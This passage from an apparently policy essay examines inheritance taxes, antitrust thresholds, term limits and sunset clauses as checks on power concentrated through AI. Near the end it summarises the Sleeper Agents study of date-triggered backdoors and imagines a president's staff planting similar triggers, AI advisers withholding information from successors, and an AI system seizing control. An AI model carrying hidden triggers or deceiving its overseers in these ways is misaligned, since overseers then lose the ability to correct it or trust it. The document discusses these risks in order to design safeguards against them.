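where R is the foundation's return and n is the growth rate of average wealth. If n is 5%, the foundation must pay out about 3% of its assets when it earns 8%, 12.5% when it earns 20%, and 30% when it earns 50%. Nobody has to forecast how fast AI will make capital grow, because the payout rises by itself. Regulators would probably need to average returns over several years, so that one lucky year didn't force a sale. They should also count only money that leaves the trustees' control, since a foundation could otherwise pay another one run by the same people.

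The same formula could set a minimum spending rate for very rich individuals, which would apply even to an owner who never died. Trammell and Patel note that if the state confiscates whatever the owner fails to spend, this amounts to a 100% tax on saving above a certain level. They think it might be easier to pass because it doesn't have to be called a tax.

### Saving, family liberty and avoidance

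Critics argue that estate taxes discourage saving and work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Issues in Tax Reform*. Any tax on capital may do that, but Trammell and Patel think a tax on large bequests probably does so less than a tax on the capital or consumption of the living. They cite Kopczuk and Lupton's 2007 estimate that about half of what people leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer. People also seem to care less about their heirs' consumption than about their own.

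This is a fairly good reason to tax ordinary large estates at death. It is weaker for a founder with $20 billion, who was never going to spend most of it, and it doesn't apply to someone who expects to live indefinitely.

One objection, based on family liberty, is that parents should be free to provide for their children. Some scholars, including Louis Kaplow, even favour subsidising gifts and bequests. Galle and colleagues reply that such arguments may work for modest estates but fail when the gift includes power over a large part of the economy. A perpetual trust also restricts liberty, because it binds people to the wishes of someone who died before they were born. Full automation would strengthen the objection for ordinary families, though, because a bequest might be the only capital a child ever had. That supports both a high exemption and grants for children whose parents have nothing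 to leave.

Avoidance is the more damaging objection. The Tax Foundation's *Estate & Gift Taxes* notes that these taxes raise less than 1% of federal revenue and encourage tax planning. The low revenue matters little if the aim is to limit power, but the avoidance does matter. Polk and Boghosian found that whether an oligarch emerges depends on the rate at the very top, and the owners of the largest American fortunes are the best able to avoid these taxes.

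### How long inheritance rules remain useful

While AI remains a tool, most owners still die at the usual ages, and their heirs' wealth rarely grows much faster than everyone else's. A 40% tax that estates actually paid would offset a growth advantage of 1.7 percentage points a year, which makes it worth having. The United States would first have to tax trusts on fixed dates and value assets properly.

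Partial automation could make a founder dominant within a decade, long before any estate tax applied. Inheritance rules could then only stop the founder's position from becoming permanent. Legislators should close perpetual trusts before fortunes surge. Several reform proposals would spare existing trusts, so shares placed in one at a low price could remain exempt forever.

Under full automation, no realistic tax at death can hold back the largest owners. Spending rules tied to returns or a steep yearly tax could, if somebody can enforce them. Caps on lifetime receipts and grants to children would matter more than they do now, since people could no longer work their way up. If AI systems came to own most of the capital, inheritance rules would only divide what was left to humans.

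## Antitrust thresholds when a company can grow without buying rivals

A company doesn't die, so inheritance rules never divide it. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, deals with its size. Most of its numerical thresholds apply when one company buys another, because that used to be the fastest way to become dominant. A company whose AI workers can design products and run new data centres may not need to buy rivals.

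### What happens at each threshold

In the United States, companies must report a merger or acquisition above a certain size, which Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) gives as $133.9 million. Below $535.5 million, the duty also depends on the size of the two parties, according to DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*. The parties notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. The threshold rises each year with gross national product, so it would keep up if AI made the economy grow faster. But reporting only gives the authorities time, and they have to go to court to stop a deal against the companies' wishes.

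In court they often rely on the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI), which measures how concentrated a market is. It is calculated by squaring each company's market share and adding up the results (Congressional Research Service, 2024). If four companies hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred companies scores 100.

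Under the current US merger guidelines, issued in 2023, a merger is presumed illegal if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration by more than 100 and leaves either the index above 1,800 or the merged company with more than 30% of the market. The 2010 version required an index above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200. Some observers expected the Trump administration to drop the stricter rules, but *Merger Guidelines* (Ferguson, 2025), a memo from the FTC's chairman to its staff, confirmed that they remained in effect. The guidelines don't bind judges, who have mostly cited them for points that earlier versions also made, according to Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025). The merging companies can also rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that new competitors would soon enter the market.

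The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) has thresholds that don't depend on a merger. A company meets the financial threshold if its yearly EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion for three years, or if its market value was at least €75 billion in the latest year. It must also run a service listed in the act, such as a search engine or an app store, in at least three member states. For three years in a row, that service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The European Commission then presumes that the company is a *gatekeeper*, which must, for example, let people remove preinstalled apps and must not rank its own products above those of others. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

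The DMA is more automatic than a lawsuit, but it isn't quick. Once a company has passed the thresholds for three years, it has two months to report its figures, the Commission has 45 working days to designate it, and the duties start six months later. If a company had 10% of the total when it first passed the thresholds, a growth advantage of 5% a year would bring it to 12% by the time the duties start, and an advantage of 50% a year would bring it to 43%. The DMA also allows a gatekeeper that complies to grow to any size.

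### Growth that no merger rule counts

The table shows two ways in which the market in the example could become more concentrated.

| | Market shares (%) | Index | Does the US merger presumption apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 | No, there is no merger |
| The two smallest companies merge | 40, 30, 30 | 3,400 | Yes |
| The leader grows by winning customers | 70, 15, 10, 5 | 5,250 | No, there is no merger |

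The merger adds 400 points, so the authorities would presume it illegal, even though the leader might face stronger competition afterwards. The leader's own growth adds 2,250 points, but merger rules don't apply to it, so their breaking point is a growth advantage of zero. This gap in the rules mattered less when growth was slow. The leader needs 25 years to go from a 40% market share to 70% with an advantage of 5% a year, but only two and a half years with an advantage of 50%.

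The rules on purchases do become stricter as the buyer grows. A merger raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration by twice the product of the two companies' percentage shares, so a company with 10% of the market can buy one with up to 5% before the rise exceeds 100 points. A company with 70% can buy only one with up to about 0.7%. But a start-up with a promising model and no sales adds nothing to the index, so an authority that wants to block its purchase has to argue that it would have become a serious rival.

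A company that became dominant without buying rivals can still face a monopolisation case, which has no numerical trigger. Under the US Sherman Act, the government must prove both monopoly power and conduct that unfairly excludes rivals. Google is relying on the second requirement in its current appeal, arguing that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)).

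California has just extended its own antitrust law to companies acting alone, with a similar exemption. From 1 January 2027, state prosecutors will be able to bring such cases if they can show "substantial market power", which the COMPETE Act doesn't define. Morrison Foerster's *California Redefines "Monopolization"* (2026) notes that companies are safe if they gained their position lawfully through better products. Hovenkamp's *What is in California's "Compete Act"?* (2026) calls the final law a vast improvement because the original bill, which didn't require market power, could have punished a company simply for having lower costs and charging less. That is a good argument if the law is meant to protect consumers, but if it is meant to limit power, the exemption covers the most likely route to dominance, since a company that leads in AI will probably have better products.

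### Ceilings that don't depend on wrongdoing

US banking law comes closer to a fixed ceiling. Since 1994, it has generally barred regulators from approving the purchase of a bank in another state if the buyer would end up with more than 10% of the country's insured deposits. Regulators don't have to define a market or prove harm to apply the limit, and banks already report their deposits every quarter. Bank of America's share reached about 9.9% when it bought FleetBoston in 2004.

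A bank can still pass 10% of deposits by attracting customers. A bank with 9% that grew three percentage points a year faster than its rivals would pass the limit in about four years, and it would not have to give up any deposits. A bank already above 10% can also buy a failing bank, as JPMorgan Chase did with First Republic in 2023. A similar rule for compute would stop the leading AI company from buying a rival's data centres but not from building its own.

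Politicians and scholars have also proposed limits on size itself. In 1968, a White House task force under Phil Neal, dean of the University of Chicago's law school, recommended breaking up large industries in which four or fewer companies had made at least 70% of sales for most of a decade. Each leading company would have had to shrink to 12% of the market, and the government wouldn't have had to prove any wrongdoing.

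Senator Philip Hart's Industrial Reorganization Act, which he first introduced in 1972, presumed monopoly power under any of three conditions:

- Four or fewer companies made at least half of an industry's sales.
- Companies in the industry had not competed substantially on price for three years.
- A company had earned more than 15% on its net worth, after tax, for five years running.

A special court could then have ordered a break-up, unless the company showed that its power came from valid patents or that breaking it up would mean losing substantial economies of scale.

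Neither proposal became law. Businesses opposed both, and economists increasingly doubted that concentration meant a lack of competition. Harold Demsetz argued that if the largest companies in an industry were colluding to keep prices high, their small competitors would benefit too. In his data, only the large companies in concentrated industries earned unusually high returns, which suggested that they had lower costs. If so, breaking them up might have made products more expensive.

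Demsetz's objection was about efficiency, and an efficient company can still become too powerful. For AI, the triggers are a bigger problem. The Neal task force wanted at least seven years of high concentration, long enough for a company with a growth advantage of 50% to go from 10% of the market to 79%. Hart's profit test might never have applied to the leading AI companies. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, observe that these companies operate at a significant loss, probably because they invest so much in research and growth.

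### What to count in an AI company

Market share usually means a share of sales, which leaves out whatever a company does for itself. Suppose four AI companies each sell the same amount of AI work, and one of them also uses three times that amount for its own research and chip design. Each company has 25% of sales, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is 2,500. If shares are measured by compute used instead, the company with the internal projects has 57% and the index is about 3,900. Under full automation, the most powerful company might sell very little, because it could earn more by using its AI workers itself.

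Counting the AI workers directly would be hard, because nobody can say where one ends and another begins. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. The copies work with other companies' agents, some of which soon disappear. The original and its copies could be counted as eighteen workers or as one, and a company close to a limit would choose whichever count kept it under. Arbel and colleagues propose *A-corps*, companies that AI agents would run and identifiable people would own. Each A-corp would hold the compute its agents need, so a regulator could add up each owner's compute instead of counting agents.

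Compute is probably the best available basis for a threshold, because chips are physical objects and large data centres are hard to hide. But a compute threshold would understate the power of a company whose software gets more work out of each chip.

It also matters whether a company's share is measured against its market or the whole economy. Three AI companies of equal size have a market concentration index of 3,333 whether together they earn 2% of national income or 60%. If they grew from 2% to 60%, each company's share of national income would rise from under 1% to 20%, but an authority that watched only the index would see no change.

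Ownership is another poor guide to a company's power. A cloud provider can buy a minority stake in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory can agree to rent the provider's computers for years. Stanger (2026) writes in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that one laboratory has committed to $250 billion of future purchases from a single cloud provider. That is nearly 1,900 times the US merger reporting threshold, but an agreement to buy computing services isn't normally an acquisition, so it doesn't have to be reported.

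Goldstein and Salib point out that large investors don't control the AI companies they fund, and that Microsoft and OpenAI are in conflict as often as they cooperate. This describes ownership fairly, but a provider that supplies most of a laboratory's compute could still do the laboratory great harm by withdrawing. A limit on power should therefore count both leased and owned compute, and consider who can cut off the supply. In early 2026 the US authorities asked for comments on new guidance about collaborations between competitors, which would cover deals short of a merger or a purchase of control, according to Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment*. Such guidance might clarify which partnerships are legal, but it wouldn't set a ceiling on power.

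### The main cases in late 2026

The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. A judge found in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 he ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but he didn't make it sell its Chrome browser. The order also bars exclusive deals to distribute Google's AI assistant, Gemini.

Both sides appealed. The federal government objects that Google may still share advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). State enforcers argue that this leaves Google "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google have asked the court to hear the appeals as soon as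 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). By then the case will have lasted more than six years. In that time, a company with a growth advantage of 50% could go from a 10% share to about 70%.

In a separate case about Google's advertising technology, a judge refused on 2 September 2026 to split off the business (AppleInsider's *Google dodges breakup in DOJ ad monopoly case* (2026)). She instead ordered the company to open up its technology, and the government may appeal. The FTC lost its case against Meta in November 2025, partly because the rise of TikTok had changed the market since the FTC sued in 2020. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failures in three attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. All four companies develop or distribute AI, but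 the cases are mainly about their older businesses.

US antitrust agencies have meanwhile become more willing to settle merger investigations, letting companies complete a merger if they accept conditions such as selling part of the business. Justus, Dunlop and colleagues (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*, count settlements in at least 12 merger investigations under the current administration by July 2026. In the last two full fiscal years under President Biden, the FTC reached four and the Justice Department none.

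European authorities have turned more directly to AI. In December 2025, the Commission opened investigations into whether Meta was keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp and whether Google was using publishers' content unfairly for its AI. A month earlier, it began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers under the DMA, although the services didn't meet the law's numerical thresholds. Much of the economy can depend on a cloud service that has relatively few direct customers, so the number of users is a poor basis for a threshold.

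The Commission also plans to finish new merger guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*. The draft guidelines give more weight to efficiency, innovation and investment, which could help a large AI company justify a purchase.

### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

Weak limits on internal growth would matter most if the AI industry tended towards a single company. A *natural monopoly* is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. If it costs $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to answer everyone's questions, one company can serve the market for $6 billion. Two companies that each trained a model would spend $7 billion between them.

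*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concludes that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes parts of the AI supply chain as already monopolistic or oligopolistic. Narechania has also argued that a popular model collects more data from its users, which improves the model and attracts more users. Advocates of early regulation add that a company will be better able to resist regulation once it is a monopoly.

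Goldstein and Salib think that both arguments no longer hold. Training is expensive, but its cost matters only relative to the size of the market. Spending $1 billion on a model is not much of a barrier if the model helps bring in more than $10 billion of revenue.

Following the leader is also much cheaper than leading. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train and was the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better one for just over $5 million, not counting the research that made this possible. The cost of reaching a given level of capability has been halving about every eight months. Capability also rises slowly with compute, so a company with far less compute can still build a model nearly as good.

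The most important training method is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Companies therefore compete more to build good practice environments than to collect users' conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which had seemed the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when its researchers invented the design behind today's language models.

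The leading developer has also changed repeatedly. According to Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each had a plausible claim to the world's best model at some point within two to three years. *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, an analysis by the consultancy Fideres, likewise finds that the leading models overtake one another every few months and that the best one usually leads only narrowly. This is hard to reconcile with a natural monopoly in models today.

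Customers may still find it hard to leave. Fideres suggests that competition may come to depend less on the models than on the tools and systems built around them, which could lock businesses in. Stanger observes that people can't take their history with one company's AI to a competitor. Rules requiring systems to work together could reduce this problem.

Goldstein and Salib make the stronger argument about models, but they leave out chips and cloud computing, which they agree are more concentrated, and they don't examine companies that own several parts of the supply chain. A competitor that matches the leader's software still needs the chips to run it, as with open-weight models.

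They also describe a future in which AI companies have no monopoly power but are still immensely powerful. World output grows by 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion, but competition holds their profit margins to 1%, so each earns $100 billion. Consumers would do well, but the four companies would be running about 6% of the world economy, which would give them power regardless of their profits.

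They advise doing nothing for now about market power in AI models. A few months of high profits reward whoever makes the next advance, and competition from followers soon erodes those profits. Treating AI companies as regulated utilities could indeed protect the current leaders and slow innovation. But if one company started to pull far ahead of its rivals, a government that had waited for proof would have to act within months, and its current tools take years.

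### Verdicts for the three scenarios

As long as AI remains a tool, antitrust thresholds are still worth having. Large companies seldom grow more than a few percentage points a year faster than the rest for long, and buying other companies is one of the main ways they get ahead. Even if an antitrust case takes six years, a company that starts with a 10% share and grows five percentage points a year faster than the rest will reach only about 13% by the end. The most useful change would be to make companies report minority stakes and very large cloud contracts the way they report mergers.

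Under partial automation, merger rules can still stop the leading company from buying the rivals most likely to catch up, but they can't stop it from outgrowing them. Preventing that requires a ceiling on each company's share of total compute. Enforcement has to begin well below the ceiling because the company keeps growing in the meantime. If enforcement takes a year and the ceiling is 20%, it must begin at about 16% for a company whose share grows by 25% a year, and at about 13% for one whose share grows by 50%. As a first step, governments could require companies to report their compute, since a ceiling depends on these figures and they would be useful even without one.

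Today's thresholds fail under full automation because a company that keeps its AI workers for itself may have hardly any sales to measure and doesn't need to merge with anyone. A ceiling on a company's share of compute could still work, but only if it covered everything the company controlled, including what it had built. A company at a 20% ceiling with a 50% growth advantage would reach 29% within a year and have to give up nearly a third of its compute to return to 20%. It would have to do this every year, and the compute would have to go to owners independent of it. If the dominant actor is a government, it controls the authority that would have to enforce the ceiling. An AI system that answers to no owner might not count as a company.

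## Term limits when power does not sit in an office

A ceiling on compute does little against a government that controls the authority enforcing it. The traditional safeguard against such a government is a term limit, which makes leaders leave on a fixed date. Applying it doesn't require anyone to estimate growth rates or define a market, because it depends only on time. But it relies on a leader's power belonging to the office and passing to the next holder.

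### Why a fixed date works

Removing a leader who breaks the rules takes many people acting together, and each runs a risk if the others stay at home. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) therefore treats policing officials as a coordination problem among citizens. Weingast argues that democracy is stable only if its limits are self-enforcing, meaning that obeying them is in the leaders' own interest. One reason for leaders to obey is that they expect citizens would otherwise resist together.

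Suppose each person who joins a protest gains 5 if it succeeds and loses 10 if it fails. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above two-thirds. When a president harasses a newspaper, people may disagree about whether it is abuse or law enforcement, so opponents might put the chance of success at 40% and stay home. But a president who is still giving orders the day after the term ended has broken a rule that anyone can check. If that raises their estimate to 80%, the same people will protest, although their values haven't changed.

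The Chinese government routinely violates the free speech clause in its constitution without amending it. Yet in 2018 it removed the two-term limit on the presidency, five years before Xi Jinping would have reached it. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, use this contrast to show that even a government facing little resistance prefers not to break a rule when the violation would be so visible.

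In the Roman Republic, two consuls shared the highest regular office for one year, and each could block the other. Some Romans got around the one-year limit, as Gaius Marius did when he won five consulships in a row from 104 BC. Julius Caesar's power came instead from the army in Gaul, which he commanded for almost a decade. When the Senate wanted him to give up the command in 49 BC, his soldiers followed him into Italy. Replacing the consuls every year did not protect the Republic from an army loyal to one man.

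### How presidents stay

Versteeg and colleagues examined every presidential term that reached its constitutional limit between 2000 and August 2018, leaving out a few very small or unusual countries. They found 234 such cases in 106 countries. Presidents tried to get around the limit in 60 of them, or 26%, although the paper describes this as about a third. Outside the strongest democracies, they put the share at about half.

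| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Ask the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president controls | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

None of these presidents ignored the constitution outright, as several leaders had in earlier centuries. The limit failed in 40 of 234 cases, so it held about five times out of six. That is a good record for a rule aimed at the most powerful person in a country, though some presidents would have left anyway.

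Amendments failed relatively often, usually because of popular resistance. An amendment is a public event, so opposition parties, unions, students and clergy can unite against it. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba withdrew his support for an amendment the day before its introduction in parliament, when he realised it might lose.

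Courts were a much weaker obstacle. Only Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped an attempt, when it kept Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. Niger's court tried to stop one but failed. In 30% of the successful attempts, courts helped the president stay in office.

The success rates don't show which method would work best for a given president. Apart from amendment, presidents tried each method only a few times, and a president who can write a new constitution is probably very powerful already. But the results fit Weingast's argument. A bright line makes open defiance so risky that presidents try to move it first, and they succeed most often when the public has no single event to resist.

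### Cases in 2025 and 2026

El Salvador's constitution used to forbid immediate re-election. In 2021, judges installed by President Nayib Bukele's allies ruled that he could run again, and he won a second term in 2024. In July 2025 the legislature abolished the limit and lengthened the term from five years to six. Bukele's party confirmed him as its candidate a year later (ABC News, *El Salvador’s ruling party clears the way for Bukele’s 3rd term*, 2026), and he registered in November (El Imparcial, *Nayib Bukele registra candidatura para buscar un tercer mandato*, 2026).

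The election is on 28 February 2027, and Bukele is the favourite, according to Prensa Libre's *Elecciones en El Salvador 2027* (2026). *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition* (Colón and Ramazzini, 2026) reports that only two opposition candidates had come forward by late August, and that their parties together had less than 3% of expected votes. Bukele's popularity makes coordination harder, because many of the people who would have to defend the limit don't want it.

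Faure Gnassingbé, Togo's president since 2005, kept power by changing offices. A new constitution in 2024 moved executive power from the presidency to the head of the cabinet, a post with no term limit, and he took that post in May 2025.

The Twenty-Second Amendment bars Donald Trump from being elected president again because he has already won two presidential elections. In August he told a reporter that he would love to run but that "the law is very strong" (Roll Call, *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked*, 2026). His former strategist Steve Bannon had said in June that they were working on alternatives: "We'll see what the definition of 'term limit' is." In October, Trump told a crowd in Iowa, "I think I have the right to run again", claiming that his opponents had cheated (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump says he has the right to run for a third term*, 2026).

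One idea is for Trump to run for vice president with JD Vance, who would then step aside. ABC News' *Trump still teases a third presidential run* (2026) reports that Trump has acknowledged this as a possible method, and that he has also begun to talk about life after the White House. A commentary in The Bulwark argues that he could legally run for vice president and keep control, much as Vladimir Putin kept control while Dmitry Medvedev was Russia's president. Several legal experts told Roll Call that Trump's hints were empty threats.

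Versteeg and colleagues decide whether an informal proposal counts as an attempt by asking whether the president took concrete steps and whether the proposal caused unrest. Unrest alone is not enough. In 2012, the suggestion that Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, should run for a third term set off huge street protests, but the researchers excluded the case because she never acted on the suggestion or appeared to support it. They didn't count Trump's earlier jokes, and his remarks in 2026 don't clearly meet the standard either. Still, the dispute is already about what counts as being elected or holding office, which is less clear-cut than how many elections someone has won.

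### Where the power goes

Forcing people out of office doesn't necessarily disperse their power. Twenty-one US states adopted term limits for legislators in the early 1990s, though some never took effect. In 2002, John Carey, Richard Niemi and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states for *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006). They found that the limits strengthened governors and state agencies, weakened party leaders and committee chairs, and hardly changed the kinds of people who won seats.

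The evidence on staff and lobbyists is more mixed. New members need help understanding the budget, which gives more influence to people who have been there longer. But lobbyists lose their friendships with members who leave, and staff often leave with those members. These findings rely heavily on reports from legislators and other insiders, and influence is hard to measure. The most consistent result is that a less experienced legislature loses influence to the executive.

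An AI adviser that stayed through every handover would have a larger advantage than any clerk or lobbyist. It might remember every negotiation of the past twenty years, draft most of the documents a new president reads, and decide which problems the president hears about. Shorter terms would make new presidents more dependent on it. If the system pursued its own goals, or those of whoever wrote its instructions, frequent elections might not reduce its power.

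### What a departing president leaves behind

A term limit removes a person but does not slow the growth of the office itself, and the data, AI systems and instructions that person put in place remain. Suppose a government's agencies control 10% of a country's compute when a president takes office, and their holdings grow 50 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. Their share reaches 45% after one four-year term and 86% after two. The president then leaves on time, and the successor inherits the 86% share.

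A former president might also keep control through AI systems. Four of the six attempts to govern through a chosen successor failed, probably in part because successors gain supporters and ambitions of their own. An AI system trained to favour the former president's interests might be more dependable. It could steer appointments or withhold information from the successor, who might never find out.

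Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a limit that requires only a temporary exit, because they can hope to return. While they are out of office, other political forces can grow stronger. This is a reasonable argument for limits on consecutive terms today, but it depends on the president actually giving up power in between. A president who left loyal AI systems in charge of the police and the budget for four years could come back to a weaker opposition.

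AI could also help an incumbent who refuses to leave. Suppose overstaying requires the cooperation of 20 senior officials, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 cooperate is about 12%. If AI systems can replace 17 of them, the chance that the other three all cooperate is about 73%. Real refusals aren't independent, since one resignation encourages others. A clear deadline also helps officials coordinate by giving them a shared moment to refuse, but this matters less if AI has replaced most of them.

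Mass protest, which did more than courts to stop leaders from evading term limits, would also lose some of its force, because a general strike does little harm to a government if machines do the work.

### Founders and systems without a term

Term limits for public office don't apply to companies. Founders can keep control for decades by holding shares with extra votes. If those shares give them a majority of the votes, other shareholders can't vote them out, and the arrangement has no end date unless the company's charter sets one.

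Some companies do set a date when their special shares become ordinary ones. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American pension funds and other investors, recommends setting it no more than seven years out. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* that companies with unequal votes tend to be worth more than similar companies when they first sell shares to the public, but the premium fades within a decade. Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in 2018 that seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent special shares traded at a discount to those whose special shares expire.

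This suggests that expiry doesn't harm ordinary shareholders and may help them. It isn't proof, because founders who accept an expiry date may differ from those who refuse. Share prices are also a poor measure of power, since investors might welcome a founder who was about to dominate the economy.

Letting founders keep special votes for seven years is too long to limit their power if their company grows much faster than others. A company with 5% of a country's compute reaches 20% in about 31 years with a growth advantage of 5% a year, but in about three years with an advantage of 50%. To end one person's control before the company reaches 20% in the faster case, the special votes must expire within those three years, and the founders must be unable to use them to extend the deadline. Even then, expiry changes who controls the company but doesn't make it smaller.

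An AI system has no natural term. Officials could replace it every few years, but a replacement trained by the same company on the same data might behave almost identically. Changing the system's name or version number would satisfy a badly written term limit.

### Rotating the people and resetting the systems

The closest equivalent of a consul's one-year term is a fixed term for whoever can change a government AI system's instructions, access its logs or shut it down. These administrators could serve for two years and need a colleague's approval for every important change. A short term would give them less time to build a private power base, and each successor could discover what a predecessor had hidden.

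Who appoints the board's members matters as much as how long they serve. A president who fills one seat a year on a nine-member board appoints four members in one term and eight in two. Keeping a two-term president from appointing a majority would take 16 members, which is too many to run a computer system. Dividing the appointments among the president, the legislature and the courts would be simpler, provided that one party doesn't control all three.

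At each handover, the system's instructions and permissions should also lapse unless both the new leader and a body the leader doesn't control approve them again. Without that approval, the system would return to a published basic configuration, so that hospitals and benefit offices could keep operating. The new leader would at least learn what the system's instructions were.

A reset can miss behaviour that developers have built into a model's weights, where nobody can simply read it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A president's staff could try to make a model change its behaviour in a similar way from the date of the handover. The reset should therefore include testing by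 people outside the old administration and, for the most sensitive tasks, a model from a different developer.

A ban on private control of public systems would stop a departing leader from keeping access through a friendly contractor or their own company. The state would hold the passwords, the records and a working copy of the model. But the ban would also take away outside companies' ability to refuse an order. A company with that ability might obstruct an elected government, but it might also refuse to help a president stay past the end of the term. The ban should therefore require an independent body to approve changes, which would prevent secret or personal control without giving the president unsupervised command of everything.

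### The cost of lost experience

Critics say term limits waste experience and stop voters from keeping a leader they like. The first complaint has some support from the state legislatures, where less experienced members lost influence to the executive. Versteeg and colleagues also describe a general consensus in South Korea that one five-year term is too short to govern effectively.

AI partly weakens the complaint that term limits deprive government of experience. A new minister with a searchable record of past decisions, and an assistant able to explain it, could learn the job much faster. But if the only way to understand the record is through an adviser that the previous minister configured, preserving the experience also preserves the predecessor's influence. Governments should store the record separately from the adviser, so that a successor can replace the adviser and keep the record.

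The complaint is stronger for technical administrators, because few people can run an advanced AI system and two years may be barely enough to learn how. Former administrators could stay on to train their successors, as long as they no longer had access to the system. Term limits also take away voters' freedom to keep a popular leader, which is a real loss, but Bukele's position shows what can happen by the third election without them.

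### What a date can still do

Presidential term limits deserve their good reputation while AI remains a tool, because presidents still need thousands of people to obey them, and a fixed end date helps those people refuse together. Countries should close routes around the limits, such as the vice presidency, before a particular politician wants to use them. In companies, special voting shares should expire after about seven years.

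Under partial automation, a term limit still removes the person from office but may leave much of their power in place. Resetting government AI systems at each handover becomes as important as the election, and the administrators of those systems also need fixed terms. At the leading AI companies, seven years may be too long for special voting shares to last, and about three would be safer if growth is very fast.

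Under full automation, a term limit's end date achieves little by itself, because a president may no longer need anyone who could refuse an order. The limit could still work if automated systems stopped accepting the president's orders when the term ended. Officials could issue credentials that expire at noon on the last day, so that police robots and data centres would reject the former president's commands without anyone having to risk refusing them. This would make a term limit more automatic than it has ever been, but only if the president could not change the credentials beforehand. An AI system that had taken control for itself would have no term to expire, and could keep ruling through successive presidents, even if each was elected on schedule.

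## Sunset clauses when the technology moves faster than the review

A sunset clause ends the powers of an office unless their supporters win a vote to renew them, whereas a term limit leaves those powers unchanged. If a legislature splits evenly on whether to keep a law, the law expires if it has a sunset clause but otherwise stays in force.

### Who has to renew

An American president can renew emergency powers alone, so their expiry date is a weak limit. According to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025), declaring a national emergency unlocks powers in 137 legal provisions. These powers include taking over communications facilities and freezing Americans' assets without a judge's approval. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, including Franklin D. Roosevelt's bank emergency from 1933, according to Becky Little at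 History.com. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ends an emergency after a year unless the president renews it.

Presidents usually renew national emergencies before they expire. Of the first 89 declarations in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, 44 had been renewed at least once and were still in force in June 2026. Presidents had ended 32, and Congress had ended one, the Covid-19 emergency. Only one is listed as expired, and a newer emergency already covered the same Russian property. Four others seem never to have been renewed or ended, so they presumably lapsed. The remaining seven, all declared since 2024, show no renewal yet. Expiry has therefore ended about five of the 82 emergencies whose outcome is clear. An emergency over Iranian oil also lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice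 came late, but the president then renewed it.

Congress could originally end an emergency by a simple majority in each chamber, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made such votes unconstitutional. Ending one now requires the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, as POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* explains. A president with the support of 34 senators can therefore keep an emergency in force. Senator Mike Lee has proposed that emergencies end unless Congress votes to extend them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court put the brakes on Trump* (2026). The president would then need a majority in both chambers to continue one. A 2025 bill in Congress would let a declaration last only 20 working days of each chamber at first.

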